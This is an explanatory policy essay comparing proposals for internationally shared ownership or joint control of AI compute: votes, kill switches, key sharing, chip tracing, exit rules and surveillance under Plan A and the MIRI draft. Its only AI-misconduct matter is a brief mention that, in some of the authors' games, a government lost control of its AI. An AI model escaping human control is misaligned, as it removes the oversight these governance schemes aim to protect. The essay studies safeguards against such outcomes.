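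A shareholding gives a government a share of profits and votes but, unlike shared purchasing, no computing time. A health ministry that needed computing time would have to buy it like any other customer. The company's home country would also collect most of the tax on its profits. A shareholding might be enough for a government that mainly wants a share of the wealth from AI, but a government that fears losing access to AI would also need a supply contract that the company's home government could not easily override.

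### The designs compared

| | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht | Forethought | MAGIC | IOCCR | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mid-sized economies | EU, Canada and Australia first | US and eight allies first | Any state | Any willing state | Anyone who buys shares |
| Money | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | About $500 billion | By equity; total not specified | Support from member states | Not specified | Mostly private |
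| Owner of the chips | Not specified | The publicly owned project | Apparently the project | The laboratory would control them | Not specified | The company |
| Votes | Not specified | Not specified among full members | By equity, with 52% for the US | Wide role in the ban, narrow role in research | Strong executive; a minority can order a pause | By share class |
| Sites | A few core facilities | Several member countries | Half in the US, half in other founders | One neutral country | A few monitored sites | Home country, with some abroad |
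| Rival projects | No ban | No ban; absorbs some companies | Large training runs need approval | Banned above the limit | Banned above a limit | Several companies, or one with official backing |
| Leaving or breaking the rules | Not specified | The leaver forfeits its stake | No exit clause; loss of trade for breaking the rules | Export controls on chips | No exit clause; loss of models, then of compute | A shareholder can sell |

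### If the host seizes the chips

MacAskill's project would keep half its compute in the country most able to seize it and the other half abroad. As further protections, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and the project would encrypt its models so that reading them required the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

The second protection could use secret sharing. The project would hide the decryption key at an agreed place on a random curve that any six of its points define, and give each of the nine founders one point. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five would learn nothing about it. However, the project has to decrypt a model to run it, so a host that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the model from the chips' memory. Secure hardware would make this harder.

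MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that American leaders might never accept foreign-controlled kill switches on American soil. He suggests a milder version in which each founding member owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned 60% and broke the agreement, its partners could destroy the other 40%, leaving it with only the chips it had paid for. That seems easier for American leaders to accept, but the partners would have to be willing to destroy their own chips quickly.

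Bostrom describes a switch in which each of M countries regularly sends a coded message to the data centres, which run only as long as at least N messages arrive. Any M − N + 1 countries can therefore stop them by withholding their messages. With nine countries and N = 4, stopping them would take six. With N = 7, it would take three, which is close to the 30% that the IOCCR proposal suggests for a shared off-switch. Requiring fewer countries for a shutdown protects small members better, but it also makes it easier for a few of them to extract concessions by threatening one. A communications failure could also be mistaken for a vote to stop. The host would have physical control of the chips and might eventually find a way around the switch.

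Bostrom relies more on shareholders' political influence than on technical controls to prevent a seizure. If politicians and wealthy families in the host country own shares, they will have reasons to oppose one. He recognises that the government would be greatly tempted, because an AGI company could earn enormous profits while employing few people, and so have fewer political allies than a weapons manufacturer with factories all over the country. The argument also has a gap, because a government could compensate its own citizens and still take what belonged to foreigners. Placing some data centres abroad would help more in that case, because foreign governments could seize those in return.

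MAGIC would depend on its neutral host. Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, but a laboratory there would normally need American licences for its chips. The United States could therefore cut off a neutral laboratory's chip supply. A single site is also easy to seize or attack. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, mainly to encourage different lines of research. A network would also spread the risk of seizure or attack, but there would be more buildings to guard.

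The IOCCR proposal also includes off-switches, but it would let states attack a data centre with missiles as a last resort, after trade restrictions and sabotage had failed. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties. Only a few countries could carry out such an attack, and attacking a host with nuclear weapons might start a far worse crisis than the seizure had. According to the proposal, a gradual, clearly announced escalation would give both sides chances to step back. That assumes each side would correctly understand the other's warnings in an emergency.

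The greater danger for Leicht's coalition is that Washington refuses to license the chips and they never arrive. Leicht would have the coalition threaten in return to withhold the European lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, the memory chips that American suppliers need. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the coalition. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet because it would use up most of the members' bargaining power on a single project. Retaliation might also work too slowly, since factories could keep producing for some time with the machines they already have, while a refused licence stops a shipment at once.

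### If the largest payer demands a veto

MacAskill's proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to make every ordinary decision alone and to veto major ones. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which company develops it, need two-thirds of the votes, but the proposal contains two versions of this rule that differ in an important way.

| Decision | What the United States needs | Who could stop it |
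|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing more | Nobody |
| Major, under the draft treaty | Another 14.7% of the votes | Members with more than a third of the votes |
| Major, under the main proposal | The same, and five of the eight other founders | Also any four founders |

Under the draft treaty, the other founders could not block a major decision on their own, because they have only 15% between them. The United States could pass one without them by winning over later buyers, and it might not even need those buyers' votes. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought all of the 23% on offer and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The main proposal would still require the consent of six founders, so partners should insist on that version.

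The other founders could reasonably ask why they should pay for a project that they cannot control. MacAskill answers that the likely alternative is an American project with no foreign votes, and that this arrangement may be the most Washington would accept. That is convincing if the United States would succeed alone. But if it needs its partners' machines, materials and engineers, they should be able to get more than 15%, particularly if they negotiate as a group, as he recommends.

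Leicht's proposal avoids an American veto by leaving the United States out, but the EU would dominate a coalition with Canada and Australia. Giving each member one vote would let the two smaller members outvote the EU on how to spend mostly European money, while weighting votes by contribution would let the EU outvote them every time. Leicht does not say which rule he prefers, and instead would give the project's leaders wide independence, with the czars acting as go-betweens. Abecassis and colleagues similarly want managers to have operational autonomy. Governments that had put in $500 billion would probably still want the final say on how to spend it.

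In Bostrom's model, the largest investor could not outvote all the others if the limit on each country applied to votes as well as shares. The home government would still have a veto, because Congress could forbid a product or stop development by law, and foreign shareholders could not block this with their votes in the company. Bostrom replies that an American government would have this power over almost any project on its territory, and that shareholders would at least profit if things went well.

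No single payer could veto a pause under the IOCCR, because a minority of the other payers could impose it. This protects small countries, but it would probably keep the United States from joining, because that country receives 78% of new compute. The author expects American leaders to change their minds once they see the dangers of racing, and suggests that other states press them by warning of possible intervention. Such warnings could just as easily persuade the United States to hide and defend its data centres.

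### If a member leaves

Under Leicht's proposal, a country that left the coalition would lose what it had paid in. Members would also irreversibly commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the outset. But the threat of losing its stake deters a member least when the project is failing, which is when the coalition most needs to hold together. Suppose a member has paid in $50 billion when Washington offers it new data centres and unrestricted chips. If the project is close to the frontier, the stake may be worth far more than $50 billion, and the member will probably stay. If the project is failing, the stake is worth little and the offer looks attractive.

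The data centres would also still be in the departing country's territory. If the project owned the chips, it would have a legal claim to them, but might have to enforce it in that country's courts. Spreading the sites across countries limits the damage, since a host with a fifth of the compute could keep no more than that, and those chips would soon matter little compared with the pool's newer ones.

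A country that left would therefore care more about future chips than about the old ones. MacAskill's proposal has no exit clause, but membership includes the right to buy frontier chips, and the founders include countries that control key parts of the supply. Losing that right would badly hurt most members, but not the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The United States is also the member whose departure would do the most harm.

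Departures could even lock the project out of its own models. If four of the nine founders left with their parts of the decryption key, the other five could not decrypt the models, because that takes six parts. The project could reduce this risk by issuing new keys whenever a member gave notice, but the members would have to agree to this before a dispute began, while six of them were still willing to cooperate.

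Exit is simplest in Bostrom's model, where a government can sell its shares without asking the others. But it would then have money instead of compute, and might get a poor price in a crisis. The American government can also block foreign buyers of sensitive companies, and any limit on national holdings would exclude some of the investors most able to buy. Members of a treaty body would have to negotiate their exit, but they could ask to keep something they would otherwise lose, such as two more years of machine time.

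MAGIC and the IOCCR treat a member's departure mostly as a safety problem. Both would try to stop a former member from training large models on its own, MAGIC with export controls and the IOCCR by withdrawing computing time or switching off chips. If a state could never leave without losing its advanced AI, it would have to be very sure of the body before joining. States would have less to fear from joining if they could leave but remained bound by the limit on training. A departing state could take back some of its compute for ordinary uses, and inspectors would keep checking the rest.

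### If the shared body abuses its power

A body that controlled most frontier compute might be able to do things none of its members could do alone, such as build a model far more capable than anyone else's and use it in secret. Members could also turn it against outsiders. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to do this than a single country, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. His draft would prevent the models from being loyal to any one country or person.

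The American majority weakens those checks. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, but leaves out budgets, the size of training runs and the use of models inside the project. A simple majority could apparently decide all of these, so the United States could train a very capable model and use it for AI research within the project before any vote on deployment. Adding internal use to the list would be an easy improvement, but every addition would slow the project, and MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could make it fall behind its competitors.

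*Taking control* (2023), a related paper, presents MAGIC as a way to give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI. That is hard to reconcile with the secrecy that Hausenloy and colleagues recommend. Scientists would work in separate groups, sign agreements under which they could go to prison for leaks, and face restrictions on similar jobs after they left. The laboratory would check its research before sharing it, even with member states. These rules make sense as protection against theft, but they would also make it hard for members to discover managers misusing a model. A small team of inspectors from several countries, with full access and a duty to report to governments, could reduce this problem while keeping the research secret.

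The IOCCR's executive could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safe systems and improving defences, and others would also hold switches. But it would have the most power at the beginning, before members knew whether they could trust it. The promised return of compute has no date, and an executive that wanted to keep its powers could always argue that the situation was not yet stable. A treaty could make the return automatic unless a large majority voted to delay it.

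The minority's power to stop the IOCCR could be abused too. If hospitals and power grids came to depend on shared compute, three countries out of ten could threaten to switch it off to win an unrelated dispute. Separate switches for training and for everyday services would help, because a minority could then pause the development of new models without interrupting those already in use.

Bostrom divides power between the company and its home government, each of which can restrain the other, though they could also work together. In the single-company version, the government would help the company buy or block its rivals, and a small group of investors with special shares might control both the company and the leading technology. Several companies would avoid such a monopoly but bring back the race that many supporters of a shared body want to end. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

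MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote his proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems will speed up their own development only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI systems that do what people intend. If he is right, the project's members would gain less by accepting the dangers of a monopoly. Governments could still buy compute together for researchers and public services, but they would have much less reason to stop everyone else from buying it.

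## Joint control while countries and companies keep buying

Under joint control, countries and companies keep buying and owning their own compute, and a treaty limits what they may do with it. Two detailed proposals take this approach. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published Plan A in July 2026, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a draft treaty in 2025. Plan A would let AI advance at a slower, agreed pace, while the MIRI draft would stop the most dangerous development.

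### The rules in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as a year-by-year story, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that the American government makes good choices but tries to have every other country behave realistically. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, about a year before companies would have built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and delay it until 2040.

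Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, lists its rules on chips in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would all register with governments and accept inspections. Customers would need further permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts about their training runs and be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually, the chips would carry software that let either the United States or China halt them.

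Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and the others could check what those companies were doing. The countries would first declare their compute and pause all new training runs, for about six months in the story, while they negotiated. Training would then resume under a common ceiling on AI capabilities. Both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate until the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts. Progress would stop there while researchers, with help from those systems, worked out how to make more capable ones safe.

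The plan would rely on more chips for most of its progress and deliberately hold back better algorithms, partly because governments can count and destroy chips. The world's compute would therefore keep growing, and in the story it grows so quickly that governments limit economic growth to about one doubling a year by requiring permits for compute and robots. According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would auction the permits and pay the proceeds to their citizens. Auctions would avoid windfalls like those that power companies made from Europe's free carbon allowances, but they would also favour the companies with the most money.

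### Finding the chips

New chips would be easier to control than those already in use. Washington and Beijing could tell the few firms that design and make them to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. To trace chips already in use, the AI Futures Project would rely on suppliers' sales records and the difficulty of hiding large data centres. It estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of these chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Owners would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other side could inspect.

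The missing 1.5% would be 330,000 of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, or about a fifth of what OpenAI was using. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, the missing share would be nearly 6 million by the end of 2028. The authors calculate that a secret project with the hidden chips would still need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself, because it would have far less compute than the projects under inspection. That calculation is one reason they do not want the slowdown to last for many decades.

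The 98.5% estimate may also be too hopeful. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought about 3% of the world's AI compute into China by the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A expects to stay hidden. Many of those chips may be in ordinary data centres that the Chinese government could find if it wanted to, but Kokotajlo worries that it might try and fail. If China could not account for some of its chips, the United States would suspect a secret project, and a deal that both sides wanted could collapse. He therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

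### A switch in the rival's hands

If a deal that allows more data centres broke down after four years, developers would resume the race with far more compute than they had at the start. Kokotajlo suggests that a step that would have taken a year in 2029 might then take a month. To guard against this, Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the chips the other has added since the deal.

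It offers two ways to do this. The chips could stop working unless they regularly receive a coded message from the rival country, like the switch Bostrom describes. Or each side could build its new data centres near the other, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the rival could seize them without attacking anyone's home territory, and the operators would probably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo would use both methods, because politicians may distrust the first and companies will dislike the second.

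At 2.6-fold growth a year, chips added since the deal would make up about 98% of the total after four years, so destroying them would be an enormous setback. If owners had also retired a fifth of their old chips each year, they would be left with 41% of what they had on the day of the deal. But better algorithms would make those chips more useful. Even at the low end of Tadepalli's range for algorithmic progress, 1.54-fold a year, they could do 2.3 times as much work as the whole original stock could on the day of the deal. Plan A would slow that progress but could not reverse it, and Kokotajlo accepts that nobody can "uninvent algorithms".

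Governments might also be too afraid of the damage to use the switch. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a country that launches missiles can expect missiles in return. He says a country that breaks an AI deal might bet that its rival would rather keep its own data centres than punish the breach. Kokotajlo replies that the switch is meant to be this damaging, so that nobody destroys half the world's compute over a tariff. He admits, though, that other countries might not dare to stop an American president who announced a fairly convincing plan for safe superintelligence.

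Davidson would instead restrict the construction of data centres and let algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, developers would have to spend years building before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but he expects some safety methods to need perhaps ten times as much compute, which developers would not have. Davidson's version is the closest to shared purchasing, since a treaty that rationed new chips would have much the same effect as a shared buyer that ordered fewer.

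### Settling disagreements

The AI Futures Project describes the inspections in great detail but says little about how decisions are made. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay on an online forum, cites an example from the plan in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. China's regulators think this is acceptable, but America's want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout, and finally agree to ban it in both countries. More generally, practices are banned when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think they are unsafe.

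The essay objects that a treaty is supposed to replace that kind of contest with agreed procedures, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes was meant to. Without them, each government would give a rival the power to cripple its economy, with no rules for handling the quarrels that might lead the rival to use it. Such procedures may also be hard to set up, because with only two members every vote can end in a tie, and neither country would want to give the deciding vote to the other's friends.

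Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better structure and that even muddling through would improve on an unregulated race. He is probably right about muddling through if the deal exists, but the critic mainly worries that the missing rules would stop governments from signing it. The critic adds that radar can show when a country has launched missiles, while experts may never agree that an AI project has become dangerous. A government could then press the switch for some other reason, perhaps because its economy depended less on AI and would suffer less.

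MacAskill's draft proposal for shared ownership specifies votes to the percentage point, but it lets the United States pass every ordinary decision alone. A joint control treaty could borrow a narrower rule from Intelsat's interim agreement, which lowered the vote needed for certain decisions after 60 days of deadlock. The disputed AI practice could stay banned during those 60 days while independent experts examined it, so that neither side gained by prolonging the argument.

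Regulators might also be overwhelmed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an American agency with 200 staff that has to judge an Indian training method, a biased European model and complaints about a data centre harming fish. By the time it acts, everyone has copied the Indian method. The commenter doubts that such agencies could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and would rather dismantle the chip factories, which are much easier to find than ideas. Kokotajlo thinks this might be as good as Plan A, but worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a bigger threat if nobody else were making progress.

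### The surveillance objection

Inspectors cannot tell whether a data centre is secretly training a model without seeing some of what its chips are doing. The same critic says Plan A would tap data centres' optical cables, letting governments read the traffic as plain text. Companies could promise some consumers that nobody keeps their queries, but the plan caps the compute for this at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a weaker guarantee, and 100 billion with none. The full guarantee would thus cover about one-millionth of the total, when most businesses and political campaigns would probably depend on AI.

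Alexander replies that governments already regulate addictive medicines in a similar way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales, without creating a police state. He roughly estimates that chip making would go from an American industry with average regulation to one of the most regulated 5%. He adds that since January the US government has made chip exporters check their customers, and their customers' customers, with little protest. But those checks apply to certain exports to China, and none of them lets an official read what a user types. His comparison holds for registering chips but does not address the objection to the taps.

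Kokotajlo concedes that Plan A would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of AI use were private, and that it would also work without its ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Some participants add that the American government can already demand records from AI companies. The critic's supporters reply that direct access to the hardware would remove the need to ask. A treaty could separate the two kinds of data centre more strictly. Those that train models would be inspected closely, while the others would get simple checks that measure what sort of work the chips are doing without reading it.

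### The MIRI draft

Plan A has a rising ceiling, but the MIRI draft would set a fixed limit, banning training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit that the MAGIC proposal suggests. It would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using today's AI systems. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored site. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach the banned limit, so smaller clusters pose little danger now. However, 16 H100s could reach the lower limit in nine days, and small clusters will become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

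A limit that low makes clusters much harder to find than under Plan A. Seventeen H100s fit in a single cabinet and couldn't be detected from satellite images or electricity bills. Each government would have to find the clusters on its own territory by comparing sales records with owners' declarations. Other members could use their intelligence services and request inspections where they suspected cheating. Most of the world's large data centres could probably become monitored sites without moving their chips, so the chips that had to move would come mainly from universities and smaller companies.

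The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China, and other countries could join. Registering and consolidating chips would come first, because inspectors cannot check how owners use their chips until they know where those chips are. The 120-day deadline for this is extremely tight. Plan A's supporters expect advanced monitoring equipment to take one to two years to develop, so the first inspections would have to rely on people and simple methods, such as disconnecting the cables that let chips work together on a large training run.

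### What happens to ownership

Owners could keep their chips under both plans. Under Plan A, Google could still buy chips, hold title to them and earn money from them. Under the MIRI draft, owners could not freely move or destroy their chips. Joint control lets owners keep the rights to buy and own chips, but takes over part of their rights to use them and switch them off.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft | Exclusive shared buyer |
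|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys new chips | Licensed customers | Countries and companies, under monitoring | The common body |
| Who holds title | The customers | The existing owners | The common body or its members |
| What the rules limit | AI capabilities, and later the growth of compute | Training runs and some research | Purchases |
| More capable models | Later, under a rising ceiling | Not until they can be made safely | Depends on the pool's aims |
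| Compute for states with few chips | A promised share, but no formula | Continued access to existing AI | A share under an agreed formula |

Legal ownership of a data centre would be worth less under joint control, because the data centre could shut down if Beijing stopped sending the codes. Banks that lend against data centres would consider that risk, so companies might have to pay higher interest or ask their governments to insure them against a shutdown. That insurance could become one of the largest public costs of Plan A.

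### Speed and cost

Joint control avoids many of the delays of public purchasing. Governments would not need to hold tenders, find sites or wait for chips, and American licensing of chip exports already provides part of the means of control. But joint control requires both the United States and China to take part. A group of mid-sized states can start buying compute together without either country, as European governments have, though it may need American licences later.

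Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something similar at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo has changed his estimate at least once since it appeared, according to Lawfare. He thinks China's leaders probably do not worry much about losing control of AI and expect to win in the long run. The critic of Plan A argues that the United States is only about eight months ahead in AI models, while China leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, so Beijing may see no reason to accept such an intrusive deal. An exclusive buyer for the whole world would need the same two governments to agree and to hand over their companies' orders as well, so it would probably take even longer.

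Kokotajlo now wishes that the story had started with domestic American regulation. One of his tentative ideas is to let companies use at most 20% of their compute for research and training, with the rest serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so the rule would have cut that from about 870,000 H100-equivalents to about 350,000. He guesses that the rule might slow AI progress by 25–50%. Congress could pass it without China's agreement, and inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing.

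Joint control would also cost governments far less than shared purchasing. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's views, say that the first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the five largest American buyers put all their capital spending into data centres, monitoring would add $0.9–9 billion a year. A shared buyer that took over a tenth of that spending would need $92 billion a year.

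Building in distant countries could be much more expensive than monitoring. Delays are costly for data centres, and Mongolia has little of the power a large site needs. Governments that chose coded switches over foreign sites would avoid most of this cost, but they would have to trust the technology. Whatever they spent on joint control would also buy them no computing time.

### When a member defects

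A country that leaves a shared pool can keep the chips on its territory and loses mainly its future deliveries. Under Plan A, a country that left could lose almost everything it had built since joining. In theory that is a much stronger deterrent, but the country that imposes the penalty can expect to suffer the same loss. A shared buyer is more likely to use its weaker penalty, because withholding a member's next shipment doesn't hurt the other members and may even shorten their wait.

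The penalty must also fit the offence. A pool would do little harm to the United States by refusing it chips, but a switch controlled by other countries would threaten even the largest member. Joint control therefore has the advantage against the member that a pool is least able to punish. The two could be combined, with deliveries delayed for small breaches and the switch used for a serious one.

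Inspectors would also notice more than a shared buyer, which knows how many chips it has delivered but not necessarily what members are doing with them. The AI Futures Project has run about ten games in which players start from an agreement like Plan A, and these went better on average than its games without one. In about two of them, though, players restricted the amount of compute without checking its use and made little progress on safety. A new American government then abandoned the restrictions and lost control of its AI. So few games, run by the group that wrote the plan, prove very little, but they illustrate how a rule about quantities alone can postpone a problem without helping to solve it.

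### States with little compute

Joint control would do less for countries that have few chips. Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout, so the present distribution would be the starting point. Companies would have to publish their training methods, but this would help others catch up only in countries with enough compute to use them. Alexander reports a forecast that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute. Power would then be meaningfully more spread out than it is today, but most of the world would still be left out.

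Countries that joined would receive a share of compute, data centres on their territory and part of the wealth from AI. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and thinks their participation is not strictly necessary. Kokotajlo considers consulting them more important because key parts of the chip supply chain are in other countries. That reasoning applies to the Netherlands and Japan, which make equipment and materials that chip factories need. Kenya would have much less to bargain with. A host such as Mongolia could gain real influence because it could seize the data centres.

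Under the MIRI draft, these countries would be more equal in one respect, because nobody may train a model above the limit. But the United States and China would still own most of the chips that run existing models, and everyone else would have to rent from them. A shared pool that allocated machine time by population would give poorer countries a definite claim to some of it, which neither plan does.

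### A first stage

Joint control could make shared purchasing easier to introduce later. A registry would show what each member owned before anyone negotiated over existing chips. If it started early enough, it would also make stockpiling before a cut-off date easier to detect. Factories that already sold only to licensed customers could later check for the shared buyer's approval in the same way. Inspectors would also have several years to show that they could count chips honestly, which a shared buyer would need them to do.

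Plan A would need a buyer to obtain the compute it promises to other states, and a shared body could fill that role. Suppose the treaty reserved 2% of new chips for members with little compute. If the stock at the end of 2025 grew 2.6-fold in a year, that would add about 35 million H100-equivalents, of which the reserve would receive about 700,000. For comparison, Europe's three large and four medium gigafactories must together have at least 600,000 after expansion. The shared body could buy the reserved chips with money from the permit auctions and divide the machine time by population or need. American and Chinese companies would keep buying the other 98%.

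Joint control would not automatically create such a reserve. The treaty would still have to specify who pays for the chips, who hosts them, who uses them first and how members divide the time. The United States and China might also lose interest in a second stage once each could inspect and halt the other's data centres, since they would already have what they wanted most. The IOCCR proposal avoids this problem by starting with central control and returning compute to states later, but states would have to make the hardest concession first. Countries with little compute would do better to insist that the first treaty include the reserve and a date for its first purchase, while the United States and China still need their cooperation on chip supplies and sites.
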